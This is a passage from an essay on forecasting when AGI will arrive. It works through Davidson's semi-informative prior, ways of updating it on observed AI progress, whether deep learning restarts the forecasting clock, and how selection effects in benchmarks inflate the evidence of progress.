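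Records of how AI companies use their own models support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares time horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmark scores, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's ratios for the most capable models imply horizons on real work of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap may come from the projection, since METR didn't measure the projected horizons directly. In March, Redwood Research estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks at AI companies was only two- or threefold, though it was mainly considering a 50% success rate.

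AI may nonetheless be speeding up AI research considerably. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on unusually extensive access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

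Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations. The ECI scores of leading public models rose by 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and by 16 in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show a doubling in the rate of improvement.

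## How can observed progress be put into the prior?

Davidson's model can't take account of AI progress short of AGI because it records only whether each trial produces AGI. GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra both count simply as failures to produce it. The isolated forecaster's yearly message could list every benchmark score since 2020, but the formula has no input for them.

Each failed trial multiplies the weight on every possible value of p, the chance that a trial succeeds, by 1 − p. Suppose the forecaster also learns that the failed trial produced an impressive system, as a fraction g of failures do. The multiplier becomes (1 − p) × g. If g is the same for every p, it shrinks all the weights equally, and the estimate is the same as if the forecaster had learned only that the trial failed. Progress is therefore informative only if impressive failures are more common when AGI is easy to build than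 when it is hard. The model doesn't specify how much more common they are, so the forecaster has to.

A constant chance of success would make research like a lottery, where a ticket with five of the six winning numbers doesn't improve the odds of the next ticket. Research is probably different, and Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic. He defends it on the grounds that more realistic models gave similar answers. But he adds that this is plausible only for a forecaster who takes no view on how far away AGI is, and anyone who uses evidence of progress takes such a view.

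### Which way the evidence should push

In an appendix, Davidson outlines how other evidence should change his estimates. The gap between current systems and AGI should lower the probability that AGI arrives in the next few years. In 2021 he thought AI was far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel, doing scientific research or being a good parent. How much to subtract, and for how many years ahead, depends on the size of the gap, the speed and steadiness of progress, and how confident the forecaster is about these. Since AI has now solved famous problems in mathematics, a forecaster at the end of 2026 should subtract less than one in 2021. Some subtraction still seems right, because the best models fall short of the standard for an employee even at a small research organisation.

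The model can include the gap crudely, by assuming some failures in advance. When Davidson ruled out AGI until the end of 2025, his combined estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. With calendar years as trials, ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would lower the current figure from 2.6% to 2.1%. But this method can only lower the estimate, so it can't account for a system that turned out better than expected.

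Davidson thinks surveys of experts should raise the estimate, because the experts gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than he did. The size of the increase depends on how much the forecaster trusts the surveys. Models based on computing power should raise the estimate too. These compare the computation available to AI developers with an estimate of what a brain needs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces their history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 version, which estimates the computation needed to train a brain-like system instead of to run one, gave a median of 2050. Moravec's 30-year revision is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single model of this type.

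Economic history could move the prior in either direction. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which counts against the arrival of a technology that would make growth jump. But several models fitted to much longer records of world output predict that growth will speed up a lot this century.

Davidson also says that extrapolation works better than a prior like his when a forecaster can measure what fraction of a project is complete and how fast it is progressing. For decades, forecasters could do this with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time horizons measure AI's rate of progress, but nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI, so forecasters still can't tell what fraction of the way there AI has come.

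### Multiplying the odds

The most direct method is to multiply the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. For AGI by the end of 2036, that ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{progress} \mid \text{AGI by 2036})}{P(\text{progress} \mid \text{no AGI by 2036})}$$

Six years without AGI also have a likelihood ratio. At the end of 2020, the calendar-year version gave AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving by 2036, with 2.6 percentage points of that for the years 2027 to 2036. The chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026 was therefore 61% if it does arrive by 2036, and 100% if it doesn't. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.61, and multiplying the old odds by it lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%.

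A forecaster who starts from the 2.6% has already used the fact that AGI isn't here, and using it again would count it twice. The ratio for progress should therefore compare only futures in which AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. It measures how much more probable the observed progress is if AGI arrives in the next ten years than if it arrives later or never.

"Later or never" covers very different futures, which complicates the likelihood ratio. Davidson's combined figures give AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, a 12% chance between then and 2100, and an 80% chance after that or never. Suppose, for illustration, that progress like the last six years' had a 40% chance of happening if AGI arrives by 2100 and a 10% chance otherwise. The progress then had an average chance of 14% across the 92% of cases without AGI by 2036. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.9 (40% divided by 14%),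 which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 20%.

A second forecaster also starts at 8% for 2036 but gives 72% to the rest of the century and 20% to everything after it. This forecaster agrees with the first about how probable the observed progress was in each kind of future. But most of the cases without AGI by 2036 are now cases where it arrives later this century, and the progress was just as likely in those as in the cases where AGI arrives by 2036. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.2, and the 8% becomes 9.4%. Two people can start with the same probability for 2036 and read the evidence in the same way but still need very different likelihood ratios, so anyone borrowing another person's ratio also has to check that person's prior for later dates.

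Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a forecaster looks at five benchmark results and decides that each is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. If the five were independent, the combined ratio would be 2⁵, or 32, and the 8% would become 74%. But models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If all five results come from the same improvement in training, the later ones add little to the first, and the right ratio might be only slightly above 2, which gives about 15%. It is probably safest to treat the whole record since 2020 as one piece of evidence with a single ratio. The forecaster still has to choose that ratio, because the formula doesn't supply it.

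### Reweighting several rules

A forecaster who isn't sure which model is right can keep several of them and let the evidence shift weight between them. Davidson calls this a hyper-prior, meaning a prior over priors. Each setting of his inputs is one update rule. If rule i starts with weight $w_i$, then after evidence E its weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i \, P(E \mid i)}{\sum_j w_j \, P(E \mid j)}$$

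Rules that made the evidence probable gain weight, and the others lose it.

Davidson illustrates this with a red button. A coin toss decided how the button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before anyone presses the button, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. Then someone presses it and nothing happens. Silence had a 20% chance after heads and 99% after tails, so the probability of heads falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance that the next press makes a pop falls to 14%.

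Davidson first thought this reweighting was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after finding that fixed weights produce contradictions. Suppose one theory says each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound, another says the button never makes one, and Alex always gives the two theories equal weight. Alex then puts the chance of a sound at 25% for every press, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But Alex also gives a 50% probability to the button never making a sound, so that chance can't be more than 50%. Someone could use this mismatch to sell Alex a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

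In Davidson's report, the weights change only in response to AGI not having arrived, and for reasonable rules they don't change much. If first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight, they have 39% and 61% by the end of 2020, and six more years without AGI shift these by less than one percentage point. The effect is much larger for rules that made early success likely. If 20% of the initial weight goes to AGI being impossible and the rest to a single rule, the weight on "impossible" rises to only 23% by 2020 when the rule's first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67% when it is 1/10, because 64 years of failure were very improbable under that rule. As a result, someone who thought AGI looked easy in 1956 can end up with a lower estimate for 2036 (5.9%) than someone who thought it looked fairly hard (7.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/50).

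To use progress in this way, the forecaster needs rules that assign a probability to progress, and none of Davidson's do. Even "AGI is impossible" doesn't imply that AI would have stopped improving after GPT-3. So the forecaster has to add rules that cover both when AGI will arrive and what AI systems will be able to do before then.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that under one rule current methods lead to AGI fairly directly, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40%. Under another, AGI needs several breakthroughs nobody has thought of, and the chance by 2036 is 4%. If the first rule starts with 10% of the weight, the combined probability is 7.6%, close to Davidson's. If the progress since 2020 was three times as probable under the first rule as under the second, the first rule's weight rises to 25% and the combined probability rises to 13%.

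Updating the weights on a list of rules has two advantages over using a single likelihood ratio. The forecaster has to write down what each view of AI would have predicted, which other people can then dispute, and the probabilities for every date update at once. But no matter how much progress there is, the answer can never go above that of the most optimistic rule on the list, here 40%. If none of the rules is right, the weight moves to whichever wrong rule predicted best, and at some point it makes more sense to reject the whole list.

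A subtler weakness is that evidence can only separate rules that predicted different things. Under one rule, AI might get very good at checkable tasks and reach AGI in 2032, while under another it gets very good at those tasks and then stalls for 50 years. If both rules assign the same probability to everything seen so far, past progress can't shift weight from one to the other.

### Counting stages

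If progress toward AGI comes in stages, then finishing some of them should be good news about the rest. Suppose researchers complete stages at an unknown rate λ, in stages per year, and that the rate is the same for every stage. A convenient prior for λ is a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a number of stages and a number of years. Gamma(1, 20 years) gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

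$$e^{-20\lambda}$$

This is a prior with an average of one stage every 20 years.

The prior is updated by adding the number of completed stages to its first parameter and the number of years observed to its second. If researchers complete four stages in six years, Gamma(1, 20 years) becomes Gamma(5, 26 years), and the average rises from 0.05 to 0.19 stages a year. That is still far below the observed pace of 0.67 stages a year, because the prior counts as 20 years of evidence and the observations cover only six.

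The chance that researchers complete exactly k stages in the next ten years is then

$$P(k) = \binom{k+4}{k}\left(\frac{26}{36}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{10}{36}\right)^{k}$$

This gives a 19.6% chance of completing no stages in ten years, 27.3% for one and 22.7% for two. If three stages remain before AGI, all of those outcomes fall short, and together they have a 69.7% chance. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 30.3%. If ten stages remain, the outcomes that fall short run from zero to nine stages, and the chance of AGI within ten years drops to 0.09%.

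Before the six years began, a forecaster with this prior who knew that seven stages were needed would have given a chance of (16/36)⁷, or 0.34%, of finishing all of them within 16 years. Completing four stages during those years multiplied that chance by nearly 90. A forecaster who knew that 14 stages were needed would have seen a similar proportional rise but still ended up below 0.1%. So a forecaster can be right that progress has been astonishing, update on it correctly, and still think AGI within ten years is very unlikely.

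The first results column below uses the assumptions so far. The second uses a weaker prior, Gamma(1, 5 years). The last keeps the original prior but assumes that the pace doubles from now on, for instance because AI speeds up AI research.

| Stages left | Chance of finishing within ten years | With a 5-year prior | If the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| 2 | 53% | 87% | 82% |
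| 3 | 30% | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 7% | 44% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 6% | 3% |

The chance depends heavily on the prior for the pace and on any speedup. But even with a favourable assumption about either one, it is more than ten times as high with three stages left as with ten.

A forecaster can't tell from the record of progress which row to read. Completing four stages in six years is equally probable whether AGI needs seven stages or 14, since in both cases researchers were working through the first four. The likelihood ratio between "three left" and "ten left" is therefore 1. Progress shows how fast researchers are moving, and it rules out AGI needing only four stages. It doesn't show how many are left, unless the forecaster has some reason to think that a fast pace and a short path go together.

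Spreading the probability over all the possible numbers of remaining stages doesn't help much either, because the result depends on the maximum the forecaster chooses. With the original prior, equal weight on every number from one to ten gives a 19% chance of AGI within ten years, while equal weight on one to 20 gives 10%.

What counts as a stage is also arbitrary, and the choice changes the forecast even though the history of AI stays the same. If a forecaster splits every stage in two, so that researchers have completed eight and have six to go, the 30% falls to 17% with the original prior. If the forecaster also doubles the prior pace to allow for the smaller stages, the 30% instead rises to 47%.

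Epoch AI's review of published timelines describes one such model. It starts with a distribution for the fraction of necessary insights already found, then linearly extrapolates the rate of major discoveries since 1945. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median after the year 3000. Epoch AI notes that the result is sensitive to the number of insights AGI is assumed to need. It also notes that progress could be slower than the extrapolation, since researchers may have found the easy insights first, or faster, since growing investment may speed up discovery. Epoch AI's staff had little trust in the model and gave it 3% of the weight.

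### When stage models agree with the simple one

Davidson also tested stage models, which divide the work of developing AGI into several parts, and found that they hardly changed his answer. In one version researchers can work on the parts in parallel, and in another they have to finish each part before starting the next. He set both to give AGI about a 25% chance within the first 100 years, as in his central case. Both gave much lower chances in the early decades, since nobody could have finished every part by 1960. But the parallel version came within a factor of two of the simple model's yearly chance after about 35 years, and the sequential version did so after about 50.

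A case with two parts shows where this agreement comes from. Davidson gives each part a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance that researchers had finished a given part by the end of 2020 is 64/163, or 39%, so the chance that they had finished both is 15.4%. By the end of 2036, these chances rise to 45% and 20.0%. Since AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%, compared with 4.2% in the simple model.

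The 5.4% is a weighted average of two cases. Given that AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, there was a 56% chance that only one part was missing, in which case the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8.9%. There was a 44% chance that both were missing, in which case it was 0.8%. The isolated forecaster knows only that the project isn't finished, so can't rule out the first case, which supplies nearly all of the 5.4%.

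A forecaster who can see the state of the field no longer averages over its possible states. If they can tell that one part is finished, their estimate rises to 8.9%, and if they can tell that neither is, it falls to 0.8%. The simple model gives 4.2% in both cases. Agreement within a factor of two therefore holds only for forecasters who don't take progress into account, so it doesn't support using the simple model after observing progress.

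Davidson's stage models also differ from the Gamma calculation by treating the difficulty of each part as independent of the others, so quick success with one doesn't make the next look any easier. Davidson shows how strong this assumption is by supposing that AGI had 1,000 parts and that researchers had finished 997 of them by 2020 but had been trying and failing to finish the other three since 1956. Even if each part started with Laplace's very optimistic 50% chance of being finished in the first year, the probability of finishing the last three by 2036 is just 0.8%. In the Gamma model, all stages share one rate, so 997 successes would make the last three look easy.

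The record since 2020 gives each assumption some support. Larger training runs and reinforcement learning improved many different skills at once, as one would expect if the stages shared a common pace. But research judgment is still weak and may not transfer well between fields. If AGI depends on a few abilities like that, the doublings in METR's time horizons are weak evidence of when those abilities will arrive. Davidson calls full independence fairly unrealistic, and partial independence seems most likely. Progress on checkable tasks would then be some evidence of when AGI will arrive, but weaker evidence than the Gamma model implies.

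### Averaging forecasts

Many forecasters skip all of this and simply average an outside-view probability with an inside-view one. With weight w on the outside view, the arithmetic average is

$$P = w\,P_{\text{out}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{in}}$$

The main alternative is to average the odds geometrically:

$$\text{odds} = (\text{odds}_{\text{out}})^{w} \times (\text{odds}_{\text{in}})^{1-w}$$

If the outside view gives 8%, the inside view gives 50% and both have equal weight, averaging the probabilities gives 29%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 23%. The choice of method matters more when one forecast is extreme. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the two methods give 26% and 9%.

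In its review, Epoch AI took arithmetic averages of forecasts from explicit models and geometric averages of forecasts from people's judgment. The arithmetic average makes sense if each model's weight is the probability that the model is right. Epoch AI asked its staff for something close to this, the probability that a model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate.

The staff disagreed widely about how to weight the models. One gave Davidson's model 50% and Cotra's 42%, while another gave Davidson's 8% and Cotra's 83%. When applied to the review's figures for 2050, the first set of weights implies a 26% chance of AGI or transformative AI by then, and the second about 41%. Epoch AI warns that the combined result depends on these weights, and even more on the method of averaging.

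Averaging is also a poor way to learn from new evidence, because progress changes only the inside view and the weights stay fixed. Suppose new evidence triples the odds of AGI. Arithmetically averaging forecasts of 8% and 50% and then updating gives 55%, while updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 48%. Geometric averaging gives the same result in either order, but it still doesn't shift weight toward whichever forecast did better.

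Averaging forecasts is sometimes the wrong way to combine them. A comment in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* points out that if AGI has to meet several conditions, one should take the latest of their dates. If one model forecasts when there will be enough computing power and another forecasts when researchers will have the necessary ideas, AGI can't arrive until both are in place, so the midpoint of the two dates doesn't estimate when it will arrive.

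The same discussion also mentions weighting each forecast by its precision (one divided by the variance), which applies when two forecasts of the same quantity both follow a bell curve. If one forecast centres on 2050 with a standard deviation of 20 years and the other on 2090 with 40 years, the combined forecast centres on 2058 with a standard deviation of about 18 years. The combined forecast is narrower than either original, which is reasonable only if the two rest on separate evidence.

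Forecasts of AGI share a lot of evidence. Even Davidson's outside view and Cotra's inside view aren't independent, because he took his projection of computing prices from a draft of her report, along with her estimate of the computation that evolution used. If the price projection is wrong, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't cancel the error. The judgment-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review may already incorporate some of the models it covers, so averaging the two groups could count Cotra's model twice, once directly and once through forecasters who have read it.

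A single forecaster can also count the same progress twice. Suppose a forecaster starts from the outside view's 8%, decides that recent progress deserves a likelihood ratio of 5, and gets 30%. The forecaster then averages this with an inside-view forecast of 50% that rests on the same benchmarks, and arrives at 40%. Averaging the original 8% with the 50% would have given 29%, almost the same as the update alone.

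Combining an expert's forecast with the outside view can also count the historical record twice. An expert who privately thinks the chance is 60% may say 40% out of respect for that record. Averaging the 40% with the outside view's 8% then lowers the figure a second time, to 24%. Before combining two forecasts, it is therefore worth asking what each forecaster would have said without the other's evidence, though few published forecasts include enough detail to answer that.

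## Does deep learning restart the clock?

Under Davidson's rule, a failure in 1965 lowers the estimate as much as a failure in 2025. Many of the older failures came from methods that today's systems don't use, so a forecaster could ignore them and start counting in 2012. That September, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, soon became the main approach to AI.

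Davidson's definition of a start-time allows the clock to restart. He counts from the beginning of a period if earlier failures provide almost no evidence about the chance of success during it. Whether deep learning began such a period is disputed, and the answer matters much more to some forecasters than to others.

### The case for a later start

Many AI programs before deep learning followed hand-written rules. Their failure is good evidence that such rules are a hard way to build AGI, but much weaker evidence about networks that learn from data.

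Earlier researchers also had very little computing power. In Epoch AI's list of training runs, even AlexNet used only 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1/660,000 of what GPT-3 used. Davidson considers the hypothesis that nobody can develop AGI with less computation than a human brain performs in two weeks, or about 10²¹ FLOP. The first system on Epoch AI's list to exceed that is a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, from January 2016. If the hypothesis is right, every earlier attempt was bound to fail, even if AGI is easy to build with enough computing power.

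*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems released since 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29), roughly in line with improvements in chips. After 2010, it doubled about every six months (4 to 9), leaving aside a few exceptionally large systems. Only 19 systems cover the first 58 years, but the confidence intervals are far apart, so the change is hard to dismiss as noise.

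The exact date is less clear, because there was no sudden jump. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 over 2012 because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by 2010, and speech-recognition groups were turning to deep learning before AlexNet. Starting in 2012 instead barely changes the later doubling time, from 5.6 months to 5.7.

The faster trend has also lasted. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates, running to May 2024, and found growth of 4.1 times a year since 2010. For the two years after the original study, growth was 4.4 times a year, though the confidence interval was very wide (1.5 to 11.8).

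Faster growth in computing power doesn't by itself justify restarting the clock. A forecaster who counts trials by computing power has already allowed for it by counting more trials. A restart would be justified only if the same increase in computing power is more likely to produce AGI with deep learning than with earlier methods. Sevilla and colleagues can't settle this, because they studied the computing power used to train systems and not how close those systems came to AGI.

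### How much a restart changes

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years since 1956, but only 14 since 2012. The formula for the next k trials then gives these probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
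| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 16.4% |

With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, a restart in 2012 adds only half a percentage point to the estimate. Restarting can only undo the effect of past failures, which was small for a forecaster who expected to wait centuries. A restart would double the estimate only if the first-trial probability were at least 1/33, and Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 would be difficult to justify.

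The estimate rises much more if the forecaster also raises the first-trial probability for the new period. A value of 1/50 implies even odds of AGI by 2005 if the count starts in 1956, which might have seemed too optimistic, but by 2061 if it starts in 2012, which is easier to believe. A forecaster could use 1/300 for the old regime and 1/50 for the new one, which would raise the estimate from 2.6% to 13.7%. But they need a reason for the higher value, and if that reason is what deep learning has achieved, they can't also apply a likelihood ratio for the same achievements.

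Restarting has a somewhat larger effect when each trial is a 20% increase in computing power. About 118 of the 268 increases up to GPT-6 Astra came after AlexNet, so restarting there discards about 150 failures. On the growth path that seemed most reasonable earlier, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 7.5% to 9.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 12.7% to 21.6% with 1/50. Restarting in 2016 instead, when AlphaGo passed the two-week brain estimate, gives about 11% with 1/300.

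Davidson's own late-start figures are higher still. They count from 2000, which has nothing to do with deep learning. It is roughly when $1 billion could first buy enough hardware to match one estimate of the brain's computing speed. Davidson combined this date with a high first-trial probability, equal to 1/100 a year. Seen from the end of 2020, the results for AGI by 2036 were:

- 12% with calendar years as trials, up from 9% with the usual start
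- 25% with trials based on researchers, up from 15%
- 28% with trials based on computing power, up from 22%, which already gave some weight to a late start.

The researcher figure also assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 16% a year. A late start raises the estimate more when trials track researchers or computing power, because the years without AGI had lowered those estimates more and a late start cancels most of that reduction. Davidson treats late starts as aggressive cases, and his central estimate gives the 2000 start only 15% of the weight when trials are calendar years or researchers. Six more years without AGI have since lowered the 12% to 7.4%.

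### Inferring a new regime from data

A forecaster who picks 2012 by hand may be picking it for the answer it gives. A change-point model guards against this by treating the date of the break as unknown. Suppose the logarithm of training compute rises along a straight line until some date τ and then along a line with a different slope. The forecaster gives each possible date a prior probability, keeps some probability for there being no break at all, and updates:

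$$P(\tau \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\tau) \times P(\text{data} \mid \tau)$$

A bent line always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison has to penalise the extra flexibility. One common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = q \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here q is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability of the data under the best fit. Lower scores are better.

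Epoch AI applied this test to its data for 2010 to 2024. For notable models in general, adding a bend made the score worse by 6 points. It then refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data. The bent line scored better in only 42% of them, and the estimated date of the bend ranged from 2013 to 2023, so there is no clear sign of a second break. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, the bent line scored better every time, but the bend was a slowdown around 2018. Growth after the bend is 3.3 times a year if two AlphaGo systems are included and 4.2 times if they are not.

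The same method doesn't work on the record of AGI itself, because AGI has failed to arrive every year. Suppose a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives equal weight to two possibilities: that the annual chance of success has been the same since 1956, and that it was redrawn from the prior in 2012. Seventy failures in a row had a 41% chance if nothing changed and a 36% chance if there was a redraw. The redraw makes a high chance of success after 2012 more plausible, so the failures since then are slightly more surprising. The weight on a restart therefore falls from 50% to 47%, and the combined probability of AGI by 2036 is 10.5%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weights barely change.

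So the evidence for a new regime has to come from something other than AGI's failure to arrive, such as trends in computing power or test scores, and the forecaster must still decide how a break in those trends affects the chance of AGI. Someone who thinks the old failures are partly relevant could instead skip the change-point model and count each year before 2012 as half a failure. With 1/50, that gives 9.9%.

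### Earlier booms

AI researchers have believed they were in a new era before. *Timeline of AI timelines* records the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These worked well in some narrow areas, but they were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases the rules didn't cover, and the boom was over by the end of the decade.

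A forecaster in 1985 could have made much the same case for restarting the clock in 1980, pointing to a new method and a surge of investment. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the restart would have raised the chance of AGI in the following ten years from 11.4% to 15.6%. One mistaken restart does little harm, but a forecaster who restarts with every boom hardly learns from failure. After restarts in 1980 and 2012, the forecaster would now give AGI a 1 in 64 chance of arriving next year, not much below the 1 in 50 they gave for 1957. Without restarts, the chance would be 1 in 120.

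The start date can also be moved earlier. Davidson considers the argument that people have been trying to automate work since about 5000 BC. After allowing for slower technological progress in the past, he gets the equivalent of 139 extra failed years before 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, that would lower the current estimate from 7.8% to 3.7%. A forecaster who chooses the start date after the fact can therefore get quite different answers.

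Research on computing power has had the same problem on a smaller scale. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, while Lyzhov found in 2021 that growth had nearly stalled. Both used small samples. Sevilla and colleagues then proposed a new "large-scale era" beginning in late 2015, but they picked the models in it by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match. They said they weren't confident in the distinction. Two years later, Epoch AI gave a single rate for recent growth in the computing power used for both notable and frontier models, four to five times a year. The break in the trend around 2010 has held up much better.

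There are good reasons to think deep learning differs from the earlier booms. It has spread across fields that once needed separate methods, whereas expert systems needed new rules for each subject. Sevilla and colleagues found that computing power for vision and language grew at similar rates, doubling every six and five months respectively. Deep learning has also lasted longer. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary boom has a 10% chance of stalling each year. It would then have only a 23% chance of surviving the 14 years since 2012, while a method that leads all the way to AGI would be certain to survive them. This gives a likelihood ratio of 4.4 in favor of deep learning leading to AGI. If we start from the 25% chance that Laplace's rule gives based on the two earlier booms, the update raises it to 59%.

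That 59% is too high because it leaves out a third possibility, that deep learning keeps improving for decades but never produces AGI. Fourteen years of steady progress are just as likely in that case. Two earlier booms are also a very small sample, and the count depends on what qualifies as a boom.

More useful evidence would come from a period when investment grows more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace as spending levels off, the spending boom can't be the whole explanation for its progress. Progress on work that is hard to check would be even better evidence. Current AI does best where a computer can check the answer, much as expert systems did best where specialists could write down the rules. If current AI stays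 much weaker on other work, the comparison with expert systems will look more apt.

### Are reasoning models another regime?

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this is a real change of pace by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well it predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing regimes after the fact better than asking which curve fits the whole record best.

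On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data aren't clear evidence of a sudden break rather than a gradual speedup. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming.

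The size of the speedup is uncertain too. Epoch AI warns that index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which leaves only a short baseline for comparison. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, because how much a point represents depends on modelling assumptions. Gaining points twice as fast therefore needn't mean that AI is approaching AGI twice as fast.

Reasoning models are also built on ordinary models and have a lot in common with them, so the failure of ordinary models to reach AGI is still relevant. For example, DeepSeek built R1 from its ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored nearly 140 on the index and V3 scored 133, a gap of about a year's progress at the older rate. Reasoning models look more like a faster stretch of the deep-learning period than a new regime.

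Restarting the clock makes little difference to Davidson's calculation. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/50, restarting it at the end of 2024 instead of 2012 adds less than three percentage points to the probability of AGI by 2036.

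## Is the evidence of progress a fair sample?

However a forecaster updates the prior, the result depends on a record of what AI systems have done, and that record isn't a random sample. Testers choose the tasks, developers choose which results to publish, and reporters choose which of those to cover. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

### How selection changes what evidence is worth

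Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, and either 90 or 10 of them are red, with equal probability. Someone draws a ball at random and shows it, and it is red. A red ball is nine times as likely to be drawn if 90 are red as if 10 are, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability that the bag is mostly red rises from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose the person draws five times, putting the ball back each time, and shows a red ball if any came up. The chance of having one to show is almost 100% if the bag is mostly red and 41% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to 2.4. With 20 draws the ratio is only 1.1, so seeing a red ball is almost no evidence about the bag.

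If the person reports all five draws and only one was red, the conclusion reverses. That outcome is 729 times as probable if only 10 balls are red.

So a forecaster needs to ask how probable it is that they would see a result, as well as how probable it is that the result is true. For a hypothesis H,

$$P(\text{seen} \mid H) = P(\text{true} \mid H) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{true}, H)$$

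If a result is equally likely to be reported under both hypotheses, the chance of a report cancels out of the likelihood ratio and the result can be taken at face value. This applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would have made news however far off AGI was. But a forecaster also has to describe the event correctly. "AI solved a famous problem" is weaker evidence than "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" because it would have been true if AI had solved any of hundreds of problems, so it was much more probable from the start.

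### Biases that exaggerate progress

Testers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, because paying experts to judge thousands of answers is expensive. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes Open Problems, a benchmark that includes only unsolved problems whose solutions a program can verify. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a computer can grade, so benchmarks overrepresent the kind of work where AI improves fastest.

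Suppose a job consists half of checkable tasks, where an AI succeeds 80% of the time, and half of other tasks, where it succeeds 20% of the time. Its true success rate is 50%, but a benchmark with 90% checkable tasks would give 74%. A forecaster who knows the mix can correct for this by giving the other tasks more weight. If the benchmark contains none of those tasks, reweighting can't help, and somebody has to test the AI on them.

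Training data can also contain the test questions. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, a true score of 40% becomes 52%. Even problems listed as unsolved sometimes have solutions already. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", in some cases because someone had found or confirmed a solution that was years old. A model trained on the old paper can do the same. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, also note milder cases, where a model recombines known techniques. Mathematicians do that too, and it can be legitimate research, so it's hard to say how much to discount it.

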